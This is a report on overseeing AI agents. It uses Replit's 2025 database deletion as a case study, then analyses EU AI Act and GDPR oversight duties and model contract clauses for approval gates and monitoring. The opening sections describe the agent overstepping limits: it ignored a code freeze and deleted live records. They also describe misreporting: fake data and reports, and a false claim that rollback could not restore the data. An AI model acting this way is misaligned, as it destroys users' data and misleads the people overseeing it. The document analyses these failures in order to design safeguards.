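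Around 17 July he began to complain that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the order as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. According to the agent's messages, it deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

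When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had "panicked" after some database queries came back empty, and had run commands without permission. That may be roughly what happened, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the system.

The agent was also wrong about whether the database could be restored, which was much easier to check. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

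Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a *Fast Company* article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, credits Replit. It is unclear whether every record was recovered.

### What Replit confirmed

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". A production database holds the live data that an app's users depend on. A development database is for building and testing, so mistakes there should do little harm. Replit also confirmed how the agent could reach live data. Its later product announcement, carried by the news feed PulseAugur, explained that Replit apps had until then used a single database.

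Most of the rest comes from Lemkin's side, including the wording of the freeze, the number of records and the screenshots of the agent's replies. Masad didn't dispute the freeze, and wrote that Replit had heard "the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear". SaaStr states that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but this much-repeated detail is uncertain. In The Register's report, his remark about the eleven warnings follows a complaint that the agent had filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people. The number of warnings doesn't affect the analysis, because repeating an instruction doesn't make it more binding on an agent.

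Masad promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and a postmortem. Giving a refund doesn't mean accepting responsibility for lost data, and the refund could be very different from the cost of that loss.

### Why nobody stopped the deletion

Lemkin's freeze was nominally the strictest oversight model, since it required a person's permission for every change. But it was only an instruction to the model, and the platform did not enforce it. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze and concluded that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce one. He wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

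Live monitoring wouldn't have helped much either. According to *Fast Company*, Lemkin came back to the project and found the records gone, so he would have had to watch an agent he believed he had stopped.

The only remaining protection was after-the-fact review. Lemkin noticed the loss quickly and the rollback recovered the data, but SaaStr says the agent's false statement almost prevented the recovery. Delay can also make a rollback lose more work, because it discards everything done since the saved state. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week re-entering contacts, restoring the old records would have meant losing the new ones or merging the two sets by hand.

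An approval prompt would probably have prevented the deletion if it had made clear that the command would erase live records. The prompts in Anthropic's study showed only the command. Keeping the agent out of the production database is better still, because it works even when nobody is paying attention.

### The remedies, and who could have built them

Replit announced several changes within days. Some were beyond any customer's power, while others duplicated precautions that a well-informed customer could already have taken.

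| Change | When | Could the customer have done it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Rollout began in July 2025 | Partly, by renting a second database elsewhere |
| Better rollback and backups | Announced in July 2025, with optional daily backups from September 2026 | Yes, by keeping copies out of the agent's reach |
| Agent can consult Replit's documentation | 1 August 2025 | No, but the customer could read it |
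| Planning-only mode | 5 September 2025 | No, the customer could only ask the agent not to build |

Replit first introduced separate development and live databases in a beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The beta gave developers a development database by default, where they could test changes to the structure of their data without endangering the live records. On 1 August, Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer relations, announced a new screen that made the two databases easier to tell apart.

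According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, it can read live data through a read-only copy. Adding or removing a table during development affects production only when the customer publishes the app. Replit first flags anything that could remove data, lets the customer test the app on a copy of the live database with the change applied, and waits for approval.

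This is close to the design the user studies support. Replit rarely asks for approval, warns the customer about the consequence, and lets the customer try the change before accepting it. A careless click can still do damage. If the customer renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit treats the rename as a deletion and drops the data.

Customers could have built part of this themselves. Some Replit users did so in early 2025: they opened accounts with an outside database company and had the agent set up separate databases for testing and live use. But this protects the live data only if the agent can't access the live database, and a customer who pastes that database's password into the chat gives the agent access. Customers who connect an outside database to a Replit app still face this risk, because Replit's restriction covers the production database that Replit manages.

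**Rollback and backups.** Lemkin could have supplied this remedy most easily, since anyone with access to a database can export a copy and store it elsewhere without any promise from the supplier. Replit introduced a daily full backup of the production database in its September 2026 release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Customers have to switch it on by choosing how long to keep the copies. Restoring from a daily backup can lose almost a day's records, so a shop taking orders all afternoon would want more frequent backups.

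Masad attributed the agent's false statement about rollback to its lack of access to the right internal documents. Giving it those documents should make such errors rarer, but an agent can still misreport a page it has read. Lemkin told Fortune that the same things would have happened if he had known the product better, but that he would have challenged the agent's claim. Customers should learn how to restore their data before they need to, and from a source other than the agent.

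Replit (2025) released a **planning-only mode**, called Plan mode, for asking questions and preparing a list of tasks before building began. An earlier version of Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* described it as read-only, meaning the agent could inspect the project's files but not change them. That would have let Lemkin keep talking to the agent during his code freeze. SaaStr doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze, because a user who returned to building would again be relying on instructions to the agent.

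Replit has since dropped the separate mode. Its current planning guide tells customers to ask in plain language for a plan, and to say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. Replit's general introduction advises them to ask the agent to wait for approval. As these guides describe it, planning without changes again depends on the agent following instructions. The separate databases now matter more, because they limit the damage when it doesn't.

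(One customer had doubts about Plan mode from the start. Steve, in *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a thread on Replit's forum, asked the agent whether the mode was guaranteed to prevent changes, and it answered that it wasn't. But this was the agent describing its own platform again, which is how Lemkin came to believe that his data was gone.)

### Which party should have acted

Lemkin can fairly be criticised for leaving real records within the agent's reach. Professional developers don't test on live data, and Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone". Lemkin also had warning, because he had been complaining about fake data and unauthorised changes for at least a day before the deletion.

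The case against Replit is stronger. It supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them, so it could have restricted the agent for every customer at once. It advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its tools with the story of an operations manager who had no coding skills. A customer like that can't be expected to know that testing and live use should have separate databases. Even SaaStr, whose founder has spent his career around software companies, wrote that it had never imagined the two would share a database.

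Replit had probably also recognised the danger already. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes an undated Replit post on safe vibe coding that lists separate databases as a new feature. The post seems to date from a launch in May 2025, because Replit (2025) included a video called "Safe vibe coding on Replit" in its release notes of 16 May. If so, Replit was working on the missing control two months before the deletion, which would make the failure more foreseeable. The quick rollout in July would also be a poor guide to how much work the control took, since part of it may already have existed.

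Replit finished the job on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss, when it shut down the shared databases of its older system. Under that system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the two apps and their published versions could all write to the same data.

So Replit was mainly responsible for building the missing gate, though Lemkin could have arranged an independent backup. Whether that division affects legal liability depends on the contract and the applicable law, but it is a sensible starting point for assigning responsibilities.

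In a dispute that seems to date from the spring of 2026, customers did have a working control. A security firm, Red Access, reported that some customers' apps were open to the public when they should have been private. Masad replied that customers choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. No agent had overstepped its instructions. His answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a setting protects only people who know that it exists and what it does. How much responsibility the setting shifts to the customer should depend on the default and on how clearly the supplier explains the choice.

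In October 2026 Replit gave customers another such choice when it introduced a monitoring agent that investigates faults in a live app and tries to fix them. The customer normally reviews and publishes each fix, but an experimental setting called Auto-republish publishes validated fixes automatically. Before turning it on, customers should check whether fixes that alter the database still wait for approval. A customer who knowingly removes an approval step is in a much weaker position to complain than one who never had it.

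This case shows that an agent can break an explicit ban, but not how often agents delete live data. Lemkin was posting about his project every day to a large audience, and a similar loss at a small company might never have reached the press. There is no count of the Replit sessions in which an agent obeyed a freeze. To estimate p, the chance of a wrong action, a business needs records from its own agent.

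The retailer can, however, check for the same weakness before anything goes wrong. Suppose it wants no refunds paid over a weekend while it moves to a new accounting system. It could write "make no refunds until Monday" in the agent's instructions, the kind of instruction Lemkin relied on. If the retailer controls the key to its payment account, it can instead revoke the agent's access on Friday evening, and every refund call will fail until someone restores that access. If the supplier holds the key, the retailer needs a pause control from the supplier and should test it before that weekend.

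## The EU AI Act: how oversight duties are divided between supplier and customer

Replit chose which controls to add and when. The EU AI Act will limit that freedom for some AI systems. It will require the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it, and the customer to provide people who are fit to do so. The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, and these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

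### Which agents the oversight duties cover

Article 3 of the Act defines a "provider" as a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In most sales of agents, the supplier is the provider and the customer is the deployer. A business that builds an agent for its own use is both.

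The Act has no separate category for agents, but according to the European Commission, its general definition of an AI system covers them. The oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including education, credit scoring and employment. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

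Suppose the retailer opens a warehouse in Ireland and buys a second agent to screen job applicants. The agent scores each CV, invites the strongest candidates to interview and emails rejections to the rest. It is almost certainly high-risk. An agent that only booked interview times might not be, because the Act exempts some narrow tasks that pose no significant risk. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk either, since handling refunds is not among the listed uses. Its supplier must still design it so that shoppers know they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on transparency.

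Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the retailer can't take the hiring agent out of the high-risk category by having a person approve its choices. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a manager who signs off the final hire after a tool has ranked the applicants. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't change the category either. Enzai, a company that writes about AI compliance, quotes a passage of the draft that treats agents with linked actions as high-risk if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

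### What the supplier must build

Article 14, in the text published by the European Commission, requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop may be enough for some systems. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the customer to carry out, or both.

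Read alone, that choice might seem to let a supplier build nothing and write "a person must review every rejection" in the manual. But the supplier must also deliver the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
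- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

If the hiring agent emails a rejection as soon as it has scored a CV, a recruiter can't override the decision in time, even if she has been instructed to review it. The supplier would need to make the agent hold each email until she has had a chance to act. If she uses the stop control after the agent has sent 120 of 300 rejections, a safe state would presumably mean that the other 180 stay unsent and that she can see who received the first 120.

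Article 14 sets a much firmer rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a list of names. The customer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 4% of false matches. The real figure would probably be higher, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake.

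The supplier must also build in logging and provide instructions for the customer. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and the oversight measures. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They must describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people when appropriate.

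### What the customer must do

Article 26 requires the customer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The customer must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.

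A writer for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, helps customers prepare for the Act and has repeatedly met some who mistakenly believed that such duties were "the vendor's job".

The hiring agent shows why each company depends on the other:

| What the recruiter needs | Supplier's part | Retailer's part |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the scores | State the agent's accuracy and known weaknesses | Choose a competent recruiter and train her |
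| To overturn a rejection | Hold the email and provide an override | Give her the time, and the authority to disagree |
| To stop the agent | Build a stop control that leaves no half-finished work | Decide who can use it and when |
| To find a pattern of errors | Log each decision and explain the log | Keep the log and have someone study it |

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 200 of them have a career gap, many because they are parents returning to work. The agent invites only 16 of those 200 (8%), but 170 of the 800 with unbroken work histories (21%). Each rejection may look reasonable, so a recruiter who checks them one at a time could miss the pattern. She could find it in the log, but only if the supplier made the agent record enough about each decision and the retailer gave her time to compare them. The supplier can't make the retailer's staff look for the problem, and if they do find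 it, the retailer can suspend the agent but probably needs the supplier to correct the scoring model.

A contract that made the retailer "solely responsible for human oversight" therefore wouldn't remove the supplier's duty under the Act to make oversight possible. But public authorities enforce the Act, so a customer that wants its own right to a log or a stop control should write it into the contract. European model clauses exist for this. EU rules on unfair terms and product liability are a separate matter.

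### When the customer becomes the provider

A customer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the customer only adds its name, the two companies can agree to divide the duties differently.

A change of purpose is the easiest of these to make by accident. Suppose the retailer asks its general-purpose office agent to rank the CVs instead of buying a hiring agent. If the supplier didn't intend the agent for hiring, the retailer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 16, it would then have to put the system through a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements), attach the CE mark and register it. Few retailers could do this for an agent they didn't build.

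Since an amendment in July 2026, the original supplier has had more specific duties to help a new provider. These include supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. None of these duties apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the retailer with all the provider's duties but without the supplier's documentation.

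That is reasonable if the exclusion is prominent and the retailer ignores it. It is much less reasonable if the supplier's advertisements show recruiters using the agent. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, that supplier's agent would probably count as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a general-purpose system can count as high-risk unless its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses, and that marketing material is part of the evidence.

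It can also be hard to tell whether a modification is substantial. Maran, Gealy and Bisconti (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that an agent's behaviour can drift while it is running, which makes it harder to distinguish a substantial modification from adaptation the supplier anticipated. The instructions must list any changes the supplier planned in advance, so the retailer can at least check whether its own change is among them.

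Often more than two companies are involved. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, finds that supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles. If the hiring agent runs on another company's model, the agent's supplier needs a written agreement with that company covering the information and technical access the supplier requires to comply. The July amendment introduced fines for breaching this duty or the duty to help a new provider.

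### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to the hiring agent. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job application usually has such an effect. Exceptions include explicit consent and necessity for entering into a contract, but even then an applicant can ask for a person to intervene.

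A token check isn't enough to avoid Article 22. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes can hardly have considered all the data in the two seconds spent on each. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the agent's ranking might be the decision if the recruiter almost always follows it.

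### Dates and official guidance

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. It left Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model, so the retailer could buy a hiring agent in 2028 that lacks the Article 14 controls if its supplier first sold that version in November 2027. A new underlying model might end the exemption, but the amendment doesn't specify how large a change has to be. A customer should ask when the supplier first sold the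 system in the EU and what has changed since.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by the European Parliament's research service. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the oversight articles, but its May draft covers only classification. In the meantime, suppliers can consult a guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

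Guidance on agents is even less developed. The Commission has described its thinking on them as preliminary. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as one possible subject for future work.

### Whether people can do what Article 14 requires

Critics object that Article 14 relies on people to resist a bias they may not notice. The supplier has to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. In the experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, many of the specialists regarded a recommendation as mostly their own even though the agent had steered it, so a general warning might not have helped them identify which choices to reconsider.

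*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. The hiring agent could send hundreds of rejections before a recruiter had read the first. The paper also finds that the Act imposes only minimal obligations on customers to carry out the oversight measures. This seems slightly too strong, because Article 26 requires competent overseers with authority. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on decisions per person, and it leaves customers free to organise their own resources. A retailer could have one well-trained recruiter review 1,000 rejections a day and argue that it had complied.

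*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) responds that people can do much of the overseeing before the agent runs, by specifying what it may do and containing it within those limits, and can then inspect the results and revise the specification. The paper argues that this is compatible with Article 14 if the supplier builds a system that allows it and the customer carries it out. For the hiring agent, the recruiter might set a rule that the software never rejects anyone within ten points of the pass mark, and then compare rejection rates across groups each week, neither of which depends on her staying alert through hundreds of approvals.

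This answers the objection about attention well, and it fits the evidence that enforced limits work better than repeated prompts. It is less convincing for mistakes that nobody anticipated, which are one reason to have a person watching. It also leaves a problem under the GDPR, because if the recruiter sets the rules in advance and reviews only the overall results, nobody considers most of the rejections before they go out. The retailer would then need to rely on one of the exceptions to Article 22, or have someone read the CV of every applicant the agent proposes to reject.

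## Model clauses: the approval and monitoring rights a customer can demand

The AI Act probably doesn't cover the retailer's refund agent, and public authorities enforce it where it does apply. The retailer can get similar controls by writing them into its contract, and public bodies in Europe, Australia and the United States have published wording that it can borrow. They wrote it for government buyers, so it favours the customer, and most businesses lack the bargaining power it depends on. The parties also have to fill in the details of an approval gate themselves.

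### The European clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) turn many of the Act's requirements into a supplier's promises to a public customer. They are a voluntary working document, and the Commission doesn't treat them as its official position. The parties attach them to a main contract, and private buyers can adapt them.

The oversight clause repeats the five abilities in Article 14, including overriding an output and halting the system in a safe state. It may also be stricter than the Act, which lets a supplier leave some measures to the customer. The clause refers to "either one or both" types of measure but then describes only those that the supplier must put in place before delivery. This favours the customer, though it could be a drafting slip.

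The supplier must also make the system log events automatically, keep the logs it controls for the length of the contract, and hand them over when the contract ends. Live access to the logs is an optional clause, and a customer that wants to monitor its agent as it runs should select it. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the customer's environment if the customer asks.

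The retailer would probably start from the lighter version, for systems that aren't high-risk. Its Finnish text, the European Commission's *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), requires the same stop button, logging and testing. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the lighter version omits quality management, the conformity assessment, information for a register of AI systems, and the customer's right to audit the supplier.

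The audit right is the retailer's biggest loss. Under the high-risk version, a customer can audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification, and a supplier that misses the deadline for fixing a defect is in default. Under the lighter version, the supplier must still provide information showing that it complies, but the customer has no right to audit the supplier.

Neither version covers acceptance of the finished system or liability. Annex F, where the parties are supposed to describe the oversight measures, is blank apart from an instruction to fill it in, and the clause that makes it binding is optional. Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* extends the same criticism to a British set of clauses, which mostly refer to detailed schedules without proposing any default content.

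### The Australian and American clauses

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is a full contract for Australian government buyers. It requires a "circuit-breaker" that stops the system immediately. The customer must be able to trigger it both by instructing the supplier and by using a tool itself. With the tool, the retailer could stop its agent from paying out refunds on a Sunday without having to reach a help desk.

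The supplier must also stop an off-the-shelf system if it learns of an incident. For bespoke systems, the template requires the supplier to contact the customer at once to decide what to do if it reasonably expects an immediate stop to cause additional, irreversible harm.

The template gives customers less control over updates. The supplier needs approval to change the underlying model only if the new version would no longer meet the agreed requirements, such as those on its country of origin or where it stores data. An update that made the agent more generous with refunds could go ahead without approval unless the specification covered that behaviour. A customer that copies the off-the-shelf clauses should also correct the cross-references, because the clause on refusing a model change refers to clauses in the bespoke set, which the template tells these customers to delete.

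The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for federal agencies, released a draft clause covering AI agents in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require suppliers to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". Systems that use agentic processes would also have to summarise their intermediate steps and decision points. A summary is a poor substitute for a log of tool calls because it can repeat the model's own mistake.

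After objections from industry, GSA narrowed the clause in June to language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the revision in detail but does not mention human oversight, so a federal supplier should check the final text before relying on the March wording. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final clause took effect on 19 October. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers combine notice of a model change with access to the new model and the right to test it, as the GSA clause does.

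| | European high-risk version | Australian off-the-shelf clauses | US draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar, ending in a safe state | Circuit breaker the customer can operate | Right to suspend use until the supplier fixes performance problems |
| Records | Logs for the whole contract, with live access optional | Access to logs at all times during the contract | Summary of steps, decision points and sources |
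| Model changes | New assessment after a substantial modification | Approval if the change breaks agreed requirements | Reasonable effort to give 30 days' access to a major new version, 15 for a minor one |
| Testing | By the supplier, in the customer's environment on request | By the supplier, and by the customer if it wishes | By the customer, with its own benchmarks |
| Approval before a particular action | For the parties to add | For the parties to add | A general means of intervention |

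### Specifying the approval gate

Bristows advises businesses to base the authorisation an action needs on its consequences. It recommends that the contract state what triggers human review, when approval is required, and what happens if those controls fail. These proposals are a good starting point for the refund agent, though suppliers may not agree to them.

The contract needs to list the actions that require approval, with amounts. The amounts should apply to the total paid to each shopper over a period, with store credit treated as a refund, and the system should block any action that isn't on a list. The amounts depend on the retailer's tolerance for risk, which it can assess with the help of Singapore's framework.

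Software outside the model must then enforce the list, and the agent must have no other way to reach the payment system. If the gate breaks down, payments should stop, which engineers call "failing closed". The contract should require this explicitly, because a supplier that has promised a level of uptime has a reason to let payments through when the gate is down.

In line with the user studies, the clerk's screen should show the order, the price paid, the proposed refund, the destination card, any earlier refunds, and whether anyone can cancel the payment. The software should take these facts from the retailer's records.

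An approval should cover one exact action. Suppose a clerk approves a £210 refund on order 4471. The agent sends the payment call, receives no reply because of a network fault, and sends it again. If the approval covers any refund on that order, the shopper may get £420. The approval gate should store the approved order number, amount and card, and release only one payment that matches all three. If any of them changes, or a colleague refunds the order after the approval, the request should go back to a clerk.

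The retailer should decide which staff can approve refunds and up to what amount. The agent must not be able to use their accounts, because an agent that works in a clerk's logged-in browser might be able to click "Approve" itself.

If nobody responds within the time limit, the refund should not go ahead. If the refund desk works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and requests expire after 24 hours, every request that arrives between Friday evening and early Sunday morning will expire before a clerk sees it. Counting only working hours avoids this. The software should also alert a second approver before the request expires and tell the shopper about any delay.

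Finally, the gate should record the proposed action, the approver, the time, the decision and the payment that followed. It should also keep a copy of what the screen showed. If the retailer later complains about a £300 refund for a £30 kettle, the supplier may answer that a clerk approved it, but that answer is weak unless the screen showed the £30 price.

### Specifying the monitoring interface

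The monitoring interface should let managers see what the agent is doing, which payments are on hold, and how long each approval request has waited. It should alert a named person on duty when refunds rise sharply, when one account receives several, or when the agent keeps trying actions that the gate has blocked. It should also alert them if log entries stop arriving, since an empty screen could mean that the agent is idle or that logging has failed.

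Bristows recommends that the contract state how quickly a right to suspend the agent must take effect and what help the supplier must give during an incident. The Australian template's "immediately" is a good start, but a number is easier to test. To choose one, the retailer can calculate how much the agent could pay out before it stops. If r is the maximum number of refunds per minute, m the largest refund that needs no check, t the minutes before someone notices a fault, and s the minutes the stop control takes to work, the most the agent can pay out is

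r × m × (t + s).

With a cap of 20 refunds a minute, a £25 limit on each, ten minutes to notice a fault and one minute to stop the agent, the customer could lose up to £5,500. Cutting the stopping time to six seconds saves £450, while noticing five minutes sooner saves £2,500. A customer that bargains hard over the stop button but accepts poor alerts is therefore putting the smaller saving first. The cap matters even more, because without one the agent could issue hundreds of refunds a minute.

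This calculation covers only refunds that the agent pays straight away. The stop control should also freeze payments that are on hold and cancel any automatic retries. The manager then needs a list of what the agent finished, what it left half done and what it hadn't started.

The customer should be able to search the logs by shopper, order, action and approver, and to export them in a usable format. Bristows warns that the relevant records may be spread across several suppliers. A shared reference number would let the retailer match the agent's call with the clerk's approval and the bank's payment. A draft logging standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, includes manual interventions among the events that should be logged. It also says that more detailed logs cost more and can affect privacy.

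How long to keep the logs depends on how late a dispute might arise. In England, a business usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, so keeping logs for 30 days is not enough. But keeping every shopper's messages for six years is hard to justify under privacy law. The retailer could keep the short approval records for six years and delete the detailed logs much sooner.

The contract should require notice before the supplier replaces the model or an update changes a default. The change to Claude Code's default mode showed that an update can alter who approves an action while the customer's written policy stays the same. GSA's March draft also required notice within seven days of the supplier *identifying* a change that materially weakened safety guardrails. A refund agent could lose a lot of money in those seven days, so the retailer should ask for notice before the change takes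 effect.

### Acceptance tests and a trial

A customer should test these controls before relying on them. For the refund agent, the contract could include the following tests:

| Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Request refunds of £200 and £200.01 | Only the second requires approval |
| Approve £30, then send a call for £300 | The software refuses the call |
| Send an approved call twice | The shopper receives one payment |
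| Leave a request unanswered | It expires and no money moves |
| Disconnect the gate | Payments stop |
| Press stop during a burst of refunds | No new refund starts after ten seconds |
| Choose a refund from last week | The log shows who approved it and what they saw |

Tests of fixed rules need only a few attempts each, because the software should respond the same way every time. Tests of the model's judgement need many more. If the agent is tested with about 300 varied false claims that a parcel never arrived and accepts none of them, the retailer can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of such claims. The European clauses allow for this by requiring "probabilistic thresholds" in the supplier's tests.

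A trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The Australian template doesn't set a trial length, but notes that a related government purchasing agreement allows 45 days for acceptance testing by default. The retailer could spend the first two weeks having the agent prepare refunds while clerks make the payments, then let it pay small refunds itself. One option in the template lets the customer end the contract after testing and pay only what was due before the agreed completion date. The retailer should repeat the tests after every update that affects the model or the gate.

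### A sample schedule for the refund agent

This schedule reuses the earlier invented amounts, and its time limits are also invented. A lawyer would need to adapt the schedule to the main contract.

| Tier | Actions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic | Look up an order. Refund up to £25 to the original card. | The software logs the action. The Customer reviews a sample each week. |
| 2. Notify | Refund more than £25 and up to £200 to the original card. Order a replacement. Change an address with nothing in transit. | The software alerts the Customer. It holds refunds for one hour, and staff can cancel replacements until they ship. |
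| 3. Approve | Refund more than £200, or any amount to a different card. Make any refund that takes a shopper's total above £200 in 30 days. Change an address with a parcel in transit. Promise compensation. | The software blocks the action until an authorised person approves it. |

1. The strictest applicable tier governs each action. Store credit counts as a refund. The software must block account deletions and any action not listed above.
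2. The Supplier must enforce the tiers in software that the agent cannot change or bypass. If that software fails, the agent must make no payments.
3. Each approval covers one action with the exact details shown to the approver. It works once and expires after 30 minutes.
4. Only people whom the Customer has authorised may approve actions. After four working hours without a decision, the software must alert a second approver. After eight, it must cancel the request and notify the Customer.
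5. The software must limit automatic refunds to 20 a minute. When the Customer uses the stop control, the agent must start no new action after ten seconds, and all held payments must stay on hold.
6. The Supplier must keep approval records for six years and other logs for 13 months, and let the Customer search and export them.
7. The Supplier must give 30 days' notice and test access before it changes the model or a default setting. It may make urgent security fixes at once if it notifies the Customer the same day. It must not loosen a tier without the Customer's written consent.
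8. The Customer may end the contract during a 45-day trial and pay only for the days it has used.
9. The Customer must provide enough trained approvers and respond to alerts.
10. The Supplier bears the loss from an action that its software should have blocked. The Customer bears the loss from an action that its approver allowed, unless the Supplier's software displayed wrong or incomplete information.

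Paragraph 10 allocates each loss to the party that controlled the step that failed. The main contract would have to cover the cases it leaves open, such as a wrong £20 refund that needed no approval. Bristows suggests defining the agent's expected behaviour, so that the parties have a basis for deciding who is responsible when it does something its technical permissions allow but the customer did not intend.

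### What suppliers will object to

Suppliers will object to the cost. PSC (2026), an association of US government contractors, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. Staff time for audits and incident support is likely to cost much more than storing logs. If each refund produces 100 kilobytes of logs, 10,000 refunds a day add up to about 365 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to keep. Under the European high-risk clauses, the customer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. As a cheaper compromise, the supplier can commission one independent audit a year and share the report with all its customers.

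A supplier may also say that it sells a standard product and can't rewrite it for one retailer. RDJ's *Balancing risk with innovation* asks why a commercial supplier would voluntarily accept the strict terms in an earlier draft of the European clauses for a system that isn't high-risk. Slaughter and May has similar doubts about the current, lighter version. The retailer will do better asking for settings that any customer could use, such as a field for the approval limit. It probably can't veto an update for everyone else, but it could ask for a period in which both versions are available, and the right to leave without penalty if the new one fails the retailer's tests.

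**Confidentiality** is a good reason to withhold some information, but rarely the information that oversight requires. GSA's June revision exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets. The retailer can accept the same limit, because a record such as "£210 to the original card, approved by a clerk at 14:05" contains nothing about how the model works. The supplier should also remove other customers' data from anything it shares.

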